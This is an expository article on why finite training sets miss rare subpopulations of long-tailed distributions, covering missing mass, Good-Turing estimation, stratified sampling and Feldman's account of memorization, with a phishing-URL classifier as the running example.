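# Why no training set covers the tail of a data distribution, and what outliers do to deployed classifiers

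## What is the tail of a data distribution, and what would it mean to cover it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, programs that read medical scans and systems that warn browser users about dangerous pages are all classifiers. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers supply inputs with the right answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match them. This works well for common kinds of input but less reliably for the many rare kinds, which make up what statisticians call the tail of the data distribution.

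Suppose developers are building a classifier to label any web address as harmful or harmless. Harmful addresses include those of phishing pages, which imitate login pages to steal passwords, and those of pages that install malicious software. The developers collect 100,000 addresses and label each one. They train the classifier on 90,000 of these, called the training set, and hold back the other 10,000 as a test set. The classifier's test accuracy is the share of test addresses it labels correctly, and the developers use it to predict how well the classifier will do once deployed.

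The forecast depends on the assumption that the training addresses, the test addresses and the addresses that arrive later all come independently from the same distribution. The distribution is the full range of addresses the classifier might receive, with a probability attached to each. "Independently" means that drawing one address doesn't change the probabilities for the next. Nearly every practical application departs from this assumption to some degree, according to MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*. We can still grant it at the start, because rare inputs cause trouble even when it holds exactly.

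### A mixture of very unequal parts

Web addresses come in kinds. A subpopulation is a group of inputs similar enough that learning about one member helps with the others; the login pages of small regional banks might form one, and the product pages of large online shops another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the whole distribution as a weighted sum of such groups:

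P = Σ α_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of inputs within group g, and α_g is the group's share of all inputs. To draw an address, we pick group g with probability α_g and then draw an address from P_g. The shares must add up to one, but they can be very unequal.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, applies the same picture within a single class. Images of birds divide into many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. He also defines "similar enough" more precisely, to mean that a classifier's prediction on one member of a subpopulation should correlate with its prediction on another member picked at random. The groups therefore depend partly on the classifier, and Feldman notes that they need not match any category a person would name, because they come from the often low-level features the algorithm uses. Two small banks may seem alike to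 a customer but have nothing in common for a program that reads only the characters of an address. So nobody can list the subpopulations in advance, and any count of those missing from a dataset depends on how they are defined.

A distribution has a long tail when many subpopulations are each rare but together make up a substantial share of all inputs. The textbook case is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items, the most common one accounts for about 9% of draws. The 49,000 items below the first thousand together account for about a third of draws, although each one turns up less than once in 11,000 draws.

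Real image collections have long tails. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, counted the labelled objects in SUN, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes. Windows and people appear very often, while coffins and ziggurats hardly ever appear. When they plotted the number of examples against class rank on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line, the pattern expected from a power law such as Zipf's law. They also examined variation within single classes, using a different dataset, PASCAL, in which annotators had marked the visible parts of each bus or person. Those visibility patterns, a rough record of viewpoint, pose and obstruction, also had a long tail. Most people in photographs are standing, but there are many unusual poses, and frontal and side views of buses far outnumber articulated buses.

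The finding about buses is more awkward for developers, because they can balance a dataset by collecting equal numbers of each class, but this does not balance the subpopulations within each class. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) reports that the standard image benchmarks of the time had almost equal numbers of images per category, even though the categories were not equally common in the world.

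Zhu and colleagues called their result an empirical property of the visual world and allowed that other kinds of data might lack long tails. There is separate evidence for web addresses in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022), which analysed aggregate records from several hundred million Chrome users who had agreed to share them. On Windows, one site received 17% of page loads, the top six received 25%, the top 10,000 around 70% and the top million over 95%. The sites ranked between 10,000 and one million therefore share roughly a quarter of page loads, an average of about one load in four million per site. Ruth and colleagues found no natural cutoff between the top sites and the tail.

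A site is only a rough proxy for a subpopulation, because thousands of small sites may use the same publishing software and look nearly identical to a classifier, while one large hosting service may contain many different kinds of pages. Developers also choose the distribution when they decide how to sample. The site with 17% of page loads makes up one millionth of their data if they sample uniformly from a list of the top million sites, but about 17% if they sample from page loads. A classifier could do well on one sample and badly on the other.

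### Rare classes, rare subpopulations and absent kinds

The term "rare data" often covers situations that call for different remedies. Weiss distinguishes two of them in *Mining with Rarity*. The first is the rare class, a label that few examples carry. For example, researchers working on oil spill detection used a set of 937 satellite images, of which only 41 contained an oil slick. Harmful addresses are also a rare class on the open web, and their share of all addresses is the base rate. A rare class is easy to notice by counting the labels.

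A class of any size, even a very common one, can contain a rare subpopulation. Harmless web addresses are plentiful, but very few lead to the login pages of small regional banks. Those pages can be mistaken for phishing because phishing pages copy their password forms and security wording. Counting labels does not reveal this group, because its members carry the same label as millions of news articles and recipe pages. Weiss notes that such groups are hard to identify outside artificial test problems. He expects them to make up a greater proportion of a rare class than of a common one, so a developer working on phishing has to deal with both a rare class and rare groups within it.

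Other kinds of input never occur in the training distribution. In the notation above, α_g is zero in training and greater than zero in use. The MIT notes give an extreme example, a classifier trained to read the digits 0 to 9 in Arabic numerals and then tested on Roman ones. For web addresses, a milder example would be a new domain ending that opened for registration after the developers had finished collecting data. More sampling from the same source will eventually turn up a rare subpopulation, such as the regional banks, but never the new domain ending.

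Distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the kinds of input or their frequencies. An input of a kind that could not have appeared in the training data is one sign of shift, but shift can also occur without new kinds of input. If developers take their harmless examples from a list of popular sites and users then click on links in private messages, the same subpopulations may be present in training and in use, but in quite different proportions.

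The word "outlier" has several meanings. The MIT notes use it for any data point that differs significantly from the rest, including readings from a broken sensor. Feldman reserves it for subpopulations so rare that learning them brings no significant gain in accuracy. For questions of coverage, it is convenient to define an outlier as an input from a subpopulation that is absent, or almost absent, from the training set. By this definition, the regional bank's login page is an outlier if the sample happened to miss its group. The page under the new domain ending is also an outlier, but only this second case involves distribution shift, because the training distribution could not have produced that page.

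The definition refers to the number of examples in the training set, not their percentage. Weiss gives the example of a group that makes up 1% of a dataset, which is 10 examples in a dataset of a thousand and 100,000 in a dataset of ten million. He argues that a small percentage can also cause difficulties, since a large majority can obscure the pattern in a small minority, but a group with 100,000 examples is not an outlier.

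### What a representative sample promises

The usual answer to worries about gaps in a dataset is to make the sample representative. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) shows how little agreement there is on what that means. It starts from 1979 surveys in which the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of the term, one of them only an assertion that the data are good. Two of the other uses conflict in a way that matters for the tail. A sample can be a miniature, which the paper compares to a model train set, with every subpopulation at the same relative size as in the population. Or it can provide coverage, which the paper compares to Noah's Ark. Read strictly, coverage requires at least one observation from every relevant subpopulation, in whatever proportions.

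In statistics and machine learning, a representative sample ordinarily means one drawn at random from the inputs of interest, so that each subpopulation appears, on average, in proportion to its frequency. For rare groups, no actual sample can match that proportion. If a subpopulation supplies one address in a million, its proportional share of a 90,000-address training set is about a tenth of an address. The real training set contains either none, which leaves the group out, or at least one, which exaggerates its share more than tenfold. A developer who wants to include every kind of input therefore has to give up proportionality and deliberately collect too many of the rare kinds, which requires knowing what those kinds are.

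Checking that a sample covers a distribution is no easier than collecting one that does. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. Developers can still vouch for their procedure if they sampled at random, but that requires a list to sample from, and no such list exists for the open web.

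### Containing an example and getting it right

Covering the tail can mean that the training set contains an example of each subpopulation, or that a classifier trained on the set labels the members of each subpopulation well. People easily confuse the two, and this confusion causes much of the disagreement about how serious the long tail is.

The argument from sampling concerns only whether the training set contains examples of each subpopulation. The total probability of the subpopulations that a sample omits, called the missing mass, depends on the distribution and the draw, not on the learning algorithm, so the argument applies equally to a simple list of rules and to the largest neural network. Whether a classifier makes mistakes on the omitted subpopulations depends on how its learning algorithm generalises, which requires separate evidence.

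Feldman writes that an algorithm "may not be able to predict accurately" on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it, or, more weakly, that its accuracy is likely to rise noticeably once it has. His basic mathematical model assumes this. He concentrates on problems in which, for a significant fraction of inputs, the algorithm cannot predict the label well unless that exact input was in its training data, which is true of only some real problems.

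The inference can fail in both directions. A classifier may handle an omitted subpopulation well, because members of a subpopulation help with one another by definition, but examples from outside it may help too. A classifier might label the login page of a small Slovenian bank correctly because it was trained on the pages of Austrian banks. It might also be right for a poor reason. A classifier that answers "harmless" to everything unfamiliar will be right about most unfamiliar addresses, because most addresses are harmless, but wrong about every unfamiliar phishing page.

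Having an example in the training set doesn't guarantee success either. The one regional bank in the set may be atypical of its group, mislabeled, or outweighed by tens of thousands of other pages. Yang and colleagues studied the problem that models with high overall performance can still do poorly on groups with few training examples. In Waterbirds, one of the image datasets they used, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

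### Why average accuracy conceals the tail

Test accuracy is an average, and it weights each subpopulation by its share of the inputs:

accuracy = Σ α_g × (accuracy on group g)

Suppose the login pages of small regional banks make up 0.5% of all addresses, and the classifier labels every one of them harmful. These errors lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. If the classifier is right about 99.5% of everything else, its overall accuracy is about 99%. In a test set of 10,000 addresses, it would make about 100 errors, about 50 of them on regional banks. Another classifier could have the same accuracy with its 100 errors spread evenly over all kinds of page. It would mislabel only about 1% of the bank pages, so far fewer customers would find their bank blocked by their browser.

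Overall accuracy also hides failures on rare classes, and this effect is well known. In the MIT notes' example, 0.2% of card transactions are fraudulent, so a program that always answers "not fraud" is 99.8% accurate. The standard remedy is to report results for each class separately, for example through recall, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The fraud program's recall is zero, which exposes the failure. Per-class results reveal much less about failures on a rare subpopulation. If the regional banks are 0.5% of all addresses, they are also roughly 0.5% of the harmless ones, so accuracy on harmless addresses hides errors on the banks about as well as overall accuracy does.

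The clearest real cases come from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets and aggregate measures conceal how the model performs on them. The differences in performance reached 20% on clinically important subsets. These subsets were often rare, but poor labels and subtle visual signs were also common, so rarity does not fully explain the failures. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes how a model that separates benign from abnormal lesions can perform well overall but consistently classify a rare, critical kind of abnormal lesion as benign.

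In one of the chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, the smallest group has only 574 of 338,134 training images. A classifier that misclassified every image in a group that small would lose about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to mistake for noise.

A more demanding measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subpopulation where the classifier does worst. Yang and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work, that if the shares α_g can change in any way between training and use, minimising the error under the least favourable change is the same as minimising the error on the worst group. This is because no weighted average of group errors can exceed the largest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every mixture of the groups used to calculate it, while average accuracy is valid for one set of shares.

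To compute a worst-group figure, someone has to know the groups and mark which test inputs belong to each. *No Subclass Left Behind* identifies this as the main practical obstacle, since subclasses are often unlabelled and sometimes nobody has identified them. It proposes estimating the groups from the data and then training a new model to do well on the worst of them. This can work only for groups that have members in the data. The subpopulation that supplies one address in a million will most likely be missing from both the 90,000 training addresses and the 10,000 test addresses, and in that case neither the average nor the worst-group figure contains any information about it.

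## Why does a representative sample always leave something out?

The subpopulation that supplies one web address in a million will probably be missing from a training set of 90,000 addresses, even if the developers drew those addresses perfectly at random. To see how probable this is, write p for the subpopulation's share of all inputs. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n draws miss it is

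(1 − p)^n

If one address in a million is of a certain kind, a random sample of 90,000 addresses has about a 91% chance of containing none of that kind. Developers would need about three million addresses for a 95% chance of including at least one.

If a subpopulation makes up a fraction p = 1/n of the distribution, a random sample of n examples contains one member of it on average, but has about a 37% chance of containing none. (The exact value approaches 1/e as n grows.) Even a group expected to appear three times has about a 5% chance of not appearing. Ten times as much data makes groups with p = 1/n almost certain to appear, but groups ten times rarer then have the same 37% chance of not appearing.

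### Adding up the subpopulations a sample misses

A subpopulation adds p to the missing mass, the total probability of everything unseen, if the sample misses that group and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds p(1 − p)^n. Summing over all subpopulations gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n

*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) shows that, in a sample of size n, a subpopulation contributes most to the expected missing mass when its frequency is 1/(n + 1). Much more common subpopulations add little because the sample almost certainly contains them. Much rarer ones each add little because they have so little probability. The missing mass is therefore large when many subpopulations have frequencies of about 1/n or less, as in a long-tailed distribution.

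The missing mass, which is the total probability of everything a sample leaves out, is rarely far from its expected value. Berend and Kontorovich quote an earlier result that, for a sample of n draws, the probability of a difference of ε or more is at most 2e^(−nε²). With 50,000 draws, the chance of a difference of one percentage point or more is below 1.4%.

In the earlier example of Zipf's law with 50,000 subpopulations, the subpopulation of rank i has a frequency of about 1/(11.4 × i). If developers draw 50,000 inputs, the subpopulation ranked 1,000th should turn up four or five times, and the chance of missing it is only about 1%. The one ranked about 4,400th has a frequency of one in 50,000, so the chance of missing it is 37%. For the rarest, the chance is 92%. Multiplying each subpopulation's frequency by its chance of being missed and adding the results gives an expected missing mass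 of about 17%, which means that after training, roughly one input in six would come from a subpopulation with no example in the training set.

The same calculation for other sample sizes and longer lists gives these results:

| Draws | Subpopulations in the list | Subpopulations missed | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | about 37,000 | 17% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | about 9,000 | 2.4% |
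| 5 million | 50,000 | fewer than one on average | about 0.0001% |
| 500,000 | 5 million | about 4.8 million | 28% |
| 5 million | 5 million | about 4 million | 14% |

If the list stays at 50,000, ten times the data cuts the missing mass to 2.4%, and a hundred times the data leaves practically nothing. But 500,000 draws from a list of 5 million leave a missing mass of 28%, compared with 17% for the small sample on the short list. When the sample and the list both grow a hundredfold, the missing mass falls only to 14%. People keep publishing new kinds of web page, so a developer who collects more addresses each year may see a similarly small improvement.

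Berend and Kontorovich proved a bound for finite lists of subpopulations that requires no knowledge of their frequencies. With N subpopulations and n draws, where n is greater than N, the expected missing mass is at most N/(en), where e is about 2.718, so 37N draws are enough to bring it below 1%. But a developer needs a figure for N to use the bound, and nobody has one for the open web.

When a sample of n draws comes from N subpopulations and n is no larger than N, the expected share of probability in the subpopulations it misses is at most e^(−n/N). Equally common subpopulations come very close to this limit. For 50,000 draws from 50,000 subpopulations, the limit is 37%, so Zipf's law, at 17%, is far from the worst case. Under Zipf's law, a few very common subpopulations hold much of the probability, and no sample of this size would miss them.

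### How quickly more data closes the gap

An unlimited list is a better model for a source that keeps producing new kinds of input. Zipf's law cannot describe such a list, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the frequencies could not add up to one. A steeper power law works, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to i^(−1/α), where α lies between 0 and 1. (This α describes the whole tail and is unrelated to the group shares α_g.) At α = 0.5 the frequencies fall as 1/i², while at α = 0.8 they fall more slowly, as 1/i^1.25, so the tail is heavier and closer to Zipf's law.

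A rough argument shows how fast the missing mass shrinks. After n draws, the sample has found most subpopulations with frequencies well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. Frequencies drop to 1/n at a rank proportional to n^α. The total probability beyond any rank I is proportional to I^(1 − 1/α), and putting n^α in place of I gives

missing mass ∝ n^(α − 1)

Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) give the rigorous version, which they credit to Karlin, in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*. This version also covers tails that follow a power law only approximately, with an extra factor that changes very slowly as n grows.

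To halve the missing mass, developers must multiply their data by 2^(1/(1 − α)). That means 4 times the data at α = 0.5, 32 times at α = 0.8 and 1,024 times at α = 0.9. Starting from 90,000 addresses at α = 0.8, they would need about 2.9 million to halve the missing mass and about 92 million to halve it again.

Developers can estimate α from the sample itself, because under these power laws the number of singletons divided by the number of distinct subpopulations approaches α. If 8,000 of the 10,000 distinct subpopulations in a sample are singletons, α is about 0.8. A formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues then predicts that doubling the sample would reveal about 7,400 new subpopulations. The missing mass would fall by only 13%. A data-collection project can therefore keep finding many new kinds of input while making little progress towards covering the distribution.

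The problem is mild when frequencies fall off geometrically, such as when each subpopulation is half as common as the one before. The expected missing mass is then about 1.4/n, or 0.003% after 50,000 draws, and doubling the data halves it. Only a few subpopulations ever have frequencies close to 1/n, and all the rarer ones together add up to very little. Berend and Kontorovich generalise this case. If the number of subpopulations with frequencies within a factor of two of one another never exceeds some fixed limit anywhere in the distribution, the missing mass falls at least as fast as a constant multiple of 1/n. In a power law, that number grows without limit as the subpopulations get rarer.

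For any fixed distribution, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but without restrictions on the tail, no rate is guaranteed. Berend and Kontorovich proved that for any sequence of numbers falling to zero, however slowly, some distribution has an expected missing mass above that sequence at every sample size. So no single sample size guarantees a small missing mass for every distribution.

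### Estimating the missing mass from singletons

Developers cannot compute these sums directly because they do not know the frequencies in real data. They can estimate the missing mass with the Good-Turing estimator, which is the number of singletons divided by n. Alan Turing devised it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details.

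Statisticians have since found several justifications. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions one that takes no algebra. If we remove one address from the sample and treat it as a new arrival, its subpopulation is absent from the remaining addresses only when that address was a singleton. When we repeat this for every address, the share of new arrivals from unseen subpopulations is exactly the share of singletons.

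The algebra gives the same answer. A subpopulation of frequency p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), since its single appearance can come at any of the n draws. Summing over subpopulations and dividing by n gives

expected share of singletons = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The expected share of draws that are singletons equals the expected missing mass of a sample with one fewer draw, and one draw makes almost no difference. In the Zipf example, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the draws are singletons, which matches the missing mass in the first row of the table.

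If 8,100 of the 90,000 training addresses are singletons, the estimate is that 9% of future addresses will come from unseen subpopulations. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) showed in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that the worst average squared error of such an estimate, over all possible distributions, is about 0.61/n for a large sample of size n. With 90,000 addresses, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.26 percentage points, so the 9% figure is fairly reliable. They also proved that no other method can bring the worst case below 0.25/n, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17 percentage points here.

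The estimator needs only a rule for deciding whether two sampled addresses belong to the same subpopulation, not a list of subpopulations. If developers treat every distinct address as its own subpopulation, nearly all of them will be singletons and the estimate will be close to 100%, but if they group addresses by domain ending, it will be close to zero. An estimate is informative about a classifier only if the rule groups together the inputs that the classifier treats as alike, and developers usually have to guess which inputs those are.

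They can also apply the estimator to one part of the data. Suppose 900 of the 90,000 addresses are harmful and 540 of those are singletons. Then an estimated 0.6% of future addresses (540 / 90,000) will be harmful and of an unseen kind. Harmful addresses make up 1% of the sample, so about 60% of future harmful addresses would be of unseen kinds, compared with 9% of addresses overall.

This works because the developers chose the harmful class before looking at the sample. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any region fixed in advance, the estimator's average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also shows that the estimator can fail if the same sample determines the region, as happens when developers select the inputs their trained classifier gets wrong. The estimator becomes reliable again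 if the region has to come from a sufficiently simple family.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

The guarantees so far limit the absolute error, the difference in percentage points between the estimate and the true missing mass. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) reports simulations in which the Good-Turing estimate tracked the true value closely for both a uniform and a geometric distribution. The geometric result is less impressive because the true value soon becomes tiny. Favaro and Naulet (2023) point out in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* that always estimating zero would also give an absolute error that vanishes as the sample grows. They and others therefore prefer relative error, the error as a proportion of the true missing mass.

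A heavy tail leaves more of the distribution unseen, but it also lets the estimator measure the unseen part with less relative error. Under a power law, the number of singletons grows in proportion to n^α, so random variation in the count shrinks relative to the count itself. The relative error falls roughly as n^(−α/2), and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) proved that no estimator can improve on this rate across power-law distributions.

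If each subpopulation is half as common as the one before (a geometric distribution), a sample of any size contains on average about 1.4 singletons, which are subpopulations that appear exactly once. The estimated share of the population missing from the sample is the number of singletons divided by the sample size n. This estimate varies between values such as 0, 1/n, 2/n and 3/n from one sample to the next, and more data does not reduce its relative error. Roughly one sample in five contains no singletons and gives an estimate of zero, even though an unlimited list of subpopulations always has some left to find.

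This left open whether another method could succeed where Good-Turing fails. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that for every estimator, there is a distribution on which its relative error exceeds a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, at infinitely many sample sizes.

The proof constructs distributions that cannot be distinguished by sampling. It starts with subpopulations whose frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It leaves the first whole and splits each of the others into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the pair's probability and the other three quarters. Either member can come first in the list, and each way of ordering all the pairs gives a different distribution.

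Suppose a pair far down the list has total probability u. Everything after it also adds up to u, because each pair has half the probability of the one before it. If the sample size is chosen so that about three draws should land in the pair, some samples will contain every subpopulation up to and including the pair's first member, and nothing after it. If that first member is the small one, the missing mass is 0.75u + u = 1.75u. If it is the large one, the missing mass is 0.25u + u = 1.25u.

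The sample gives only weak evidence about the order, since the first member appears on average about 0.8 times if it is small and about 2.4 times if it is large. Mossel and Ohannessian show that both distributions can produce the same sample with at least a fixed positive probability, however far down the list the pair lies. An estimate depends only on the sample, so it is the same in both cases, and no number is within 16% of both 1.75u and 1.25u. The estimator therefore fails for at least one of the two orders. Mossel and Ohannessian choose that order and repeat the argument for the next pair. The completed list is a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing as the sample grows.

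The original result is numerically very weak. The proof guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made little effort to improve these values. Ayed and colleagues later found a simpler proof but did not improve the numbers.

Favaro and Naulet proved a much stronger version. They showed that for any estimator, any fixed sample size of at least two and any relative error below 100%, there are distributions for which the estimator will exceed that error with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even among distributions with approximately power-law tails, because the power-law condition describes only what happens infinitely far down the list. It doesn't limit how misleading the part that a given sample can reach may be. Good-Turing eventually becomes accurate for each such distribution, but nobody can say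 in advance how much data that will take. To prove a guarantee that covers all the distributions at once, Favaro and Naulet had to assume more about how closely the tail follows a power law.

Developers can still learn from a sample that it is missing about 9% of the distribution, because the limits on absolute error hold for every distribution. But they cannot get a trustworthy figure for a very small missing mass, close to 1/n, without assuming something about the shape of the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the distribution is known to be exactly geometric, developers can estimate its one unknown parameter from the whole sample and calculate the missing mass from that. The estimate for the unseen part then comes from the assumed shape, which the sample offers little means of checking.

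### What the proofs assume

All these results assume a fixed set of subpopulations, an unchanging distribution, and independent draws. If there are more subpopulations than draws, the sample must miss at least one, because each draw comes from only one subpopulation. Otherwise, whether it misses any depends on chance, and a sample many times larger than the number of subpopulations will usually include them all.

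Independence is the least realistic of these conditions. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for the words in a sentence and the nucleotides in a DNA sequence. It also fails for pages collected by a web crawler, which follows links, because linked pages tend to resemble one another. A crawl of 90,000 pages will usually contain fewer subpopulations than 90,000 independent draws would, and it may contain far fewer singletons. If a crawler saved every page twice, there would be no singletons, and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero however much the crawl had missed.

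Distribution shift causes a different error. An estimate of the share of unseen inputs made at training time leaves out kinds of input that the training distribution could not produce, such as pages under a new domain ending. Even if the estimate was correct when it was made, the share can be much larger once the classifier is in use.

### Why stratified sampling helps only with groups someone has named

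In stratified sampling, developers divide the population into named groups, called strata, and draw a chosen number of examples from each. They can oversample a rare stratum by taking more than its proportional share, which can work very well.

Suppose the login pages of small regional banks make up 0.5% of all addresses, and one distinct kind of these pages makes up one in a million of all addresses. A random training set of 90,000 addresses has a 91% chance of missing that kind of page. But it makes up one in 5,000 of the regional bank login pages, so if the developers draw 10,000 addresses from those pages alone, the chance of missing it falls to about 14%.

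To do this, the developers had to think of regional banks as a group and find a list of their login pages to draw from. They needed to know about a stratum that contained the particular kind of page, but not about that kind of page itself. Each stratum still has its own tail, and the formula (1 − p)^n applies to it with p now measured within the stratum. The relevant subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, so the developers may divide the data carefully by industry, language and country and still leave many of these subpopulations rare within some stratum.

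With a fixed budget, oversampling also leaves fewer examples for everything else. If 10,000 of the 90,000 addresses come from regional banks, 80,000 remain for all other pages. An unnamed subpopulation of those other pages that makes up one in 90,000 pages overall now has a 41% chance of being missing from the sample, up from 37%.

Developers also use "oversampling" to mean copying the rare examples they already have, or giving them extra weight in training. This can help a classifier learn subpopulations that have a few examples, but not those that have none. Copying also makes the Good-Turing estimate too low if developers count singletons afterwards, because a copied singleton looks like a subpopulation that appeared twice.

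Good-Turing is more useful with stratified sampling when developers apply it to each stratum separately, before copying any pages. If the bank pages include many singletons, the developers have a reason to collect more bank pages. A high singleton count among the 80,000 other pages shows that much of that remainder is still unseen, but it doesn't identify the missing kinds, so the developers can't use it to choose which stratum to add next.

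## What does a classifier do with a kind of input it has seen once or never?

A URL classifier has to label every address it receives, including addresses from subpopulations absent from its training set. Its accuracy on those depends on how much it can learn about them from the other training examples. In the worst case it can learn nothing about them and can only guess. Feldman based a mathematical model on this worst case and used it to explain why neural networks fit even the oddest examples in their training data.

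### Labels that nobody can guess

In the simplest version of Feldman's model, each subpopulation is a single item with a fixed label. The learning algorithm may be told what frequencies to expect, for example that they follow Zipf's law, but not which item has which frequency. It receives n random draws with their correct labels, then has to label new draws from the same distribution. In the hardest case, one item's label carries no information about any other item's label.

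The best strategy is then to repeat the label of any item that appeared in the sample and guess the labels of the rest. In the earlier Zipf example, 50,000 draws from 50,000 subpopulations missed about 17% of the distribution. If there are ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best algorithm has an error rate of about 15%.

### The cost of ignoring a singleton

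An algorithm can do worse than this if it also mislabels subpopulations that did appear in the sample. Suppose it ignores a singleton because the example doesn't fit the general pattern. It will then be wrong every time that subpopulation comes up again. The expected cost is therefore the subpopulation's expected frequency, given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. Feldman calls this quantity τ1, and his theorem says that

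expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ1 × (expected number of singletons mislabelled)

The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

To see where τ1 comes from, suppose half of all inputs come from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand each, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. In a sample of 1,000 draws, about 684 subpopulations will appear exactly once, about 184 from the more common group and 500 from the rarer one. τ1 is the average frequency of these 684 subpopulations, about 0.00027. An algorithm that mislabels all of them will be wrong on a further 18% of future inputs, nearly all of them from the 184 more common subpopulations.

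In general, a subpopulation of frequency p appears exactly once with a probability proportional to p(1 − p)^(n−1). Averaging the frequencies with these weights gives

τ1 = Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1) / Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

where the sums run over the expected list of frequencies. (Feldman's exact version uses a slightly smoothed list.)

In the Zipf example, τ1 is about 0.47/n, or roughly one input in 106,000. Failing to learn from one singleton therefore adds very little error, but the sample contains about 8,500 of them. An algorithm that learned nothing from any of them would still guess a tenth of their labels correctly, so its error rate would rise by about 7 percentage points, from 15% to about 22%. With two classes instead of ten, Feldman puts the lowest achievable error at 8.5% and the increase at 4 points.

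The loss depends on how much of the distribution lies in subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If we replace the 500 more common subpopulations in the small example with 50 that each have a frequency of one in a hundred, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain several examples of each. There will still be about 500 singletons, but nearly all of them will come from one-in-a-million subpopulations, and a classifier that mislabelled every input from the singletons' subpopulations would be wrong on less than 0.1% of future inputs as a result.

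Real subpopulations contain many different inputs, so a stored example is useful only if it changes the classifier's predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman extends the theorem to this case by multiplying the added error from not fitting rare examples by the strength of this effect. He proves that the effect is strong for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example, provided that subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. He also proves it for some linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. He doesn't prove it for neural networks, but argues that they share some properties with both.

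### Why one example doesn't show how common its kind is

Suppose a training set contains a single web address on an unfamiliar domain, labelled harmless. It might lead to the login page of a small credit union whose software hundreds of other credit unions also use, to a student's project page unlike anything the classifier will receive again, or to a phishing page that the labeller failed to recognise.

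The algorithm would benefit from memorizing the credit union's page, gain almost nothing from memorizing the student's, and do better without the phishing page. But if each kind appeared once and the algorithm has no other information, it can't tell them apart. Feldman calls examples like the credit union's page "atypical", meaning that their subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. Only the student's page is an outlier in his narrower sense.

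An algorithm therefore can't benefit from the useful singletons without fitting the useless ones too. In the small example, it must store 684 labels to benefit from 184 of them.

This argument still holds when some labels are wrong, as long as the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label. The algorithm's best choice is then to accept it. Feldman shows that the extra error from rejecting the label shrinks in proportion to its lead over the next most likely one. If annotators replaced 20% of labels with random ones, at least 80% of that extra error would remain. When a mislabelled page comes from a common subpopulation, hundreds of correctly labelled pages of the same kind reveal the mistake, and fitting the wrong label can do harm. But if the phishing page is mislabelled as harmless and is the only one of its kind, nothing in the data reveals the mistake, and the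 classifier may learn to treat similar pages as harmless.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, an overview of research on memorization, accept that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that current theories wrongly lump valid but unusual examples together with noise. They describe tests that may separate the two, such as checking whether independently trained models agree about an example. Feldman's result does not rule out such tests, because in his basic model an item has no content beyond its identity and its label. A person who opens the credit union's page can often see what it is. Developers can reduce the problem by having someone inspect the singletons, although inspecting all 8,100 in a training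 set of 90,000 addresses would take a lot of work.

### What it means to memorize a label

An algorithm memorizes a label when it gets an example right only because that example was in its training data. Feldman measures this by comparing two probabilities:

memorization of example i = Pr(correct on i when trained with i) − Pr(correct on i when trained without i)

Each probability is a fraction of training runs, which differ in random choices such as the network's initial settings. If a classifier labels the credit union's page correctly in 95% of training runs that include the page and 20% of runs that leave it out, the page's memorization score is 0.75. A typical news article would score close to zero, since the classifier labels it correctly whether or not it was in the training set.

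The average memorization score over a training set is almost exactly the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. Gaps of this size were common on image benchmarks, and in older theories of learning they counted as a sign that something had gone wrong.

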